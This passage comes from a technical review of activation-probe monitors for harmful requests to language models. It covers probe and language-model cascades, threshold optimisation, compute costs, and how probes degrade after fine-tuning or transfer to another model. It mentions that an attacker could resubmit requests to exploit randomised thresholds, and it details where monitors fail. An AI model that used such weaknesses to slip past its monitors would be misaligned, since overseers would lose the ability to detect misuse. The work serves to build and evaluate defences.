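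The median is a sensible centre for these test sets because half of their texts are high-stakes. If the probe ranks texts well, the boundary between the two classes is near the median. In real traffic, almost everything around the median is harmless, and the difficult cases are near the top of the ranking.

Under the bell-curve model used earlier for error rates, if the AUROC is 0.91 and 1,000 in a million requests are dangerous, a request with the median probe score has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being dangerous. Suppose the operator can make 100,000 language-model calls.

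| Requests sent to the language model | Dangerous requests among them |
|---|---|
| The middle 10% of probe scores | 17 |
| The highest 10% of probe scores | 730 |

An operator could keep the averaging but would have to move the band to suit the base rate and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

### Optimising the two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues first consider a band centered on the probe's decision threshold. This avoids the median problem but treats both sides alike, even though false alarms and missed attacks have different weights. Their main method chooses the upper and lower thresholds separately.

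The method starts by sending every request to the language model, then reassigns requests to the probe from both ends of the ranking. For each request, it compares the weighted error if the probe decides with the weighted error if the language model decides. If letting the probe clear the next 1,000 requests at the bottom would add 2 units of error, and letting it flag the next 1,000 at the top would add 30, the method reassigns the bottom group first. Repeating this step gives the lowest achievable error for each number of language-model calls.

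A cascade can make fewer errors than the language model alone while using the language model less, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

An operator can also reach an average cost between those of two threshold pairs by choosing between the pairs at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues advise caution because an attacker could resubmit the same request until it gets the more lenient treatment. An operator who wants the lowest error never needs to randomise.

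In tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more requests to Flash eventually raised the error again. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimate ignored the extra "thinking" text that Pro produces before it answers.

For the same operating point, the paper's main text and one appendix report that the best cascade uses Flash for 8% of requests, but another appendix reports about 3%. If every request cost the same, the cascade would cost about a twelfth of what Flash costs at the first rate and a thirty-third at the second. The figure of a fiftieth could refer to a cheaper point on the curve, or the deferred requests could be shorter than average. Neither explains the difference between 8% and 3%.

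Both rates also come from a test collection with many attacks and hard negatives, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different. In Anthropic's production trial, described in the previous section, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap at most operating points. They also chose the best points from curves plotted on the test data, which tends to slightly understate the lowest error.

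Kramár and colleagues calculate the intervals using a rough approximation that treats the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two classifiers' errors. With 8% deferral, the rolling attention probe's 2.64% and Flash's 2.04% would average about 2.6%, which is worse than Flash alone. A weighted average can never be lower than both of its parts, so the approximation leaves out the effect that makes the cascade useful, which is that its error can be lower than either classifier's. The evidence for the saving in cost is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

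### Predicting whether the larger model will help

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* makes two objections to the median rule. The rule needs a whole batch of texts before it can send any of them, and it always sends a fixed share, whether or not the language model would improve the result. The first problem is easy to fix by taking the percentiles from earlier traffic, as the paper does in one version it tests. The second is harder to fix, because a probe's uncertainty does not indicate whether the language model would do better.

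The paper instead defines the delegation value of a text as

v = P_model(correct class) − P_probe(correct class).

The value v of sending a text to the language model is the probability the language model gives the correct class minus the probability the probe gives it. Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.9 that a text is dangerous and the probe gives 0.3. If the text is dangerous, v is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. If it is harmless, v is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The correct class is unknown in service, so a second probe learns to predict v from the same activations. If the prediction is above a threshold, the cascade sends the text to the language model, and the language model's score replaces the probe's.

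Two cases from the paper show how the second probe and the median rule differ. For a low-stakes report on a wrist scan, the safety probe gave a correct score of 0.051, while the language model wrongly gave about 1. The median rule would have sent this report to the language model because 0.051 was fairly close to the median, but the second probe predicted a value of −0.66 and did not send it. In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe gave a wrong score with high confidence, so the median rule wouldn't have sent the text, but the second probe did.

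The method also lets an operator choose between two guarantees. It can limit the share of texts sent to the language model, or it can meet a minimum accuracy while sending as few texts as possible. In both cases, it runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold using calibration data and accepts only thresholds that pass. Suppose the limit is 30% and the operator accepts a 10% chance of exceeding it. With 100 calibration texts, a threshold passes only if it sends 23 or fewer, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

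The experiments used attention probes on Llama-3.2-1B and four of the balanced high-stakes datasets. With Gemma-3-27B as the second stage and at most 35% of texts passed to it, the method beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. When the second stage was weaker than the probe, the method passed on only about 35% of texts, even with a limit of 80%.

Requiring an accuracy of at least 80% took more resources. The next table compares the method, over 500 random splits of the data, with one that accepts any threshold whose measured accuracy on the calibration data is high enough.

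| Result with Gemma-3-27B | With the statistical test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Splits where the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Splits where accuracy fell below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of texts sent | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The test kept failures below the permitted 10%, but it used more than twice as many language-model calls and found no acceptable threshold in a third of the splits. An operator needs a fallback for when the test finds no acceptable threshold.

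The comparison with the median rule isn't entirely fair, because the second probe learned from 1,380 labelled examples from the same datasets as the test texts, while the safety probe had only synthetic training data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with just 32 real examples, so fine-tuning the safety probe on those 1,380 might have given much of the same benefit. The second probe's predictions were also fairly rough. Their rank correlation with the true delegation values was 0.33 for the stronger language model.

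The guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data, so they don't cover a new kind of attack. Accuracy is a poor target when attacks are rare, because a system that never flags anything would meet it. An operator would do better to set a limit on missed attacks, which the statistical method allows, but checking that the limit holds requires enough labelled attacks.

### What the large savings count

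Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes add less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to run a second language model as a classifier. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs add about a millionth.

We can check the second figure roughly. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token. A single-head attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 16,384 parameters, so it needs about 33,000 operations per token.

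| Size of the classifier | Operations per token | Compared with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 61,000 times |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | 490,000 times |
| 12 billion | 24 billion | 730,000 times |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 4.3 million times |

A factor of a million is therefore about right for the medium-sized classifiers that the probes matched in AUROC, but much too high for the smallest ones. The Gemini probes are larger because they include a shared neural network and ten heads. At the width of Llama-3.3-70B, that design would need about 51 times as many multiplications as a single head, which could explain most of the hundredfold gap between the two claims.

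Neither figure covers a whole cascade, because a language model still has to check the deferred requests. If that model costs as much to run as the monitored one, checking 2% of requests adds about 2% to the bill, assuming those requests are of average length. Reviewing flagged conversations costs extra.

### When the monitored model changes

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, but operators often change the model after training the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how such changes affect probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt for four targets, then kept the probes fixed while the models changed.

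The two main kinds of change were quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. There were 2,520 comparisons across all combinations of model, target, layer, update and training run.

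| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Large drops were also more common for some targets than for others. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. We can infer from Duan's totals that the large drops for high stakes all followed fine-tuning, not quantization. They occurred in 31% of the high-stakes comparisons after fine-tuning.

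AUROC understates the problem for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The drop in detection rate is a noisy estimate because each test set had at most about 150 harmless texts. The high-stakes texts also came from simple templates, so results on real conversations may differ.

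The updated model usually still contained the information the probe needed. In a sample of 42 comparisons, a new probe trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the relevant direction, so the old probe's weights no longer matched it.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. In service, the system applies this map to the new model's activations before passing them to the original probe. Duan tried this on 216 combinations, 111 of which needed repair, and counted a combination as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC. All 111 met this lenient criterion, and the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned very close to their original AUROC. The operator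 needs to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a fixed set of prompts.

Duan didn't test attention probes. An update could misalign the query as well as the value, so that the probe weights the wrong tokens. The original thresholds may also stop working if all the scores shift, even if the AUROC stays the same. In a cascade, such a shift would send far more or far fewer requests to the language model. An operator can check for this before release by running recent traffic through the updated model and comparing the shares of cleared, deferred and flagged requests with the old ones. This needs no labels, but it can't show whether the probe still catches attacks.

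### Moving a probe to a different model

Replacing the model entirely is harder because the new one may have a different number of layers and activation vectors of a different length. The angle-based features described earlier, from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem. Each angle compares the activations from all layers at once, so an operator can move a probe to another model without collecting new labels or searching for the matching layer.

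The results for unsafe replies depended heavily on which model received the probe. The table gives AUROC for probes with mean pooling.

| Model that receives the probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer: probe trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model from the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
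| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Within the original group, the transferred probes kept 85% of the AUROC above chance, but they were too weak to rely on for Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails results for the three newer models are uncertain because only 1% to 5% of their replies were unsafe. Changing the dataset as well as the model reduced AUROC to 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other. Bakker and Louizos also report that detection at a 10% false positive rate fell more than AUROC.

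A transferred probe can fail even when the new model contains the relevant information. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a transferred probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.52 when predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B's answers would be correct, but a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

The same features may help with smaller updates to the model. Following Duan's approach, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen models and then quantized or fine-tuned the models. The angle-based probes held up better than ordinary ones.

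This portability requires more computation. With 600 fixed examples and a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, measuring the angles takes about 390 million multiplications per token. This is roughly 24,000 times as many as a single-head attention probe needs, but less than 1% of the computation needed to run the model. Once a transferred probe has passed a test on at least a small labelled set, it could serve as a temporary monitor while the operator collects labelled examples for the new model.

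### Known uses in commercial services

Google has disclosed that it uses probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. The error rates they report come from offline tests, which don't show how well the deployed probes work or how many real requests those probes flag.

Anthropic's production trial gives more information about performance in service, but it used a linear probe, so it isn't evidence about attention probes. Bakker and Louizos describe safety monitoring as a common production use of probes, but they cite the Gemini paper for this, so their statement isn't independent evidence of wider use.
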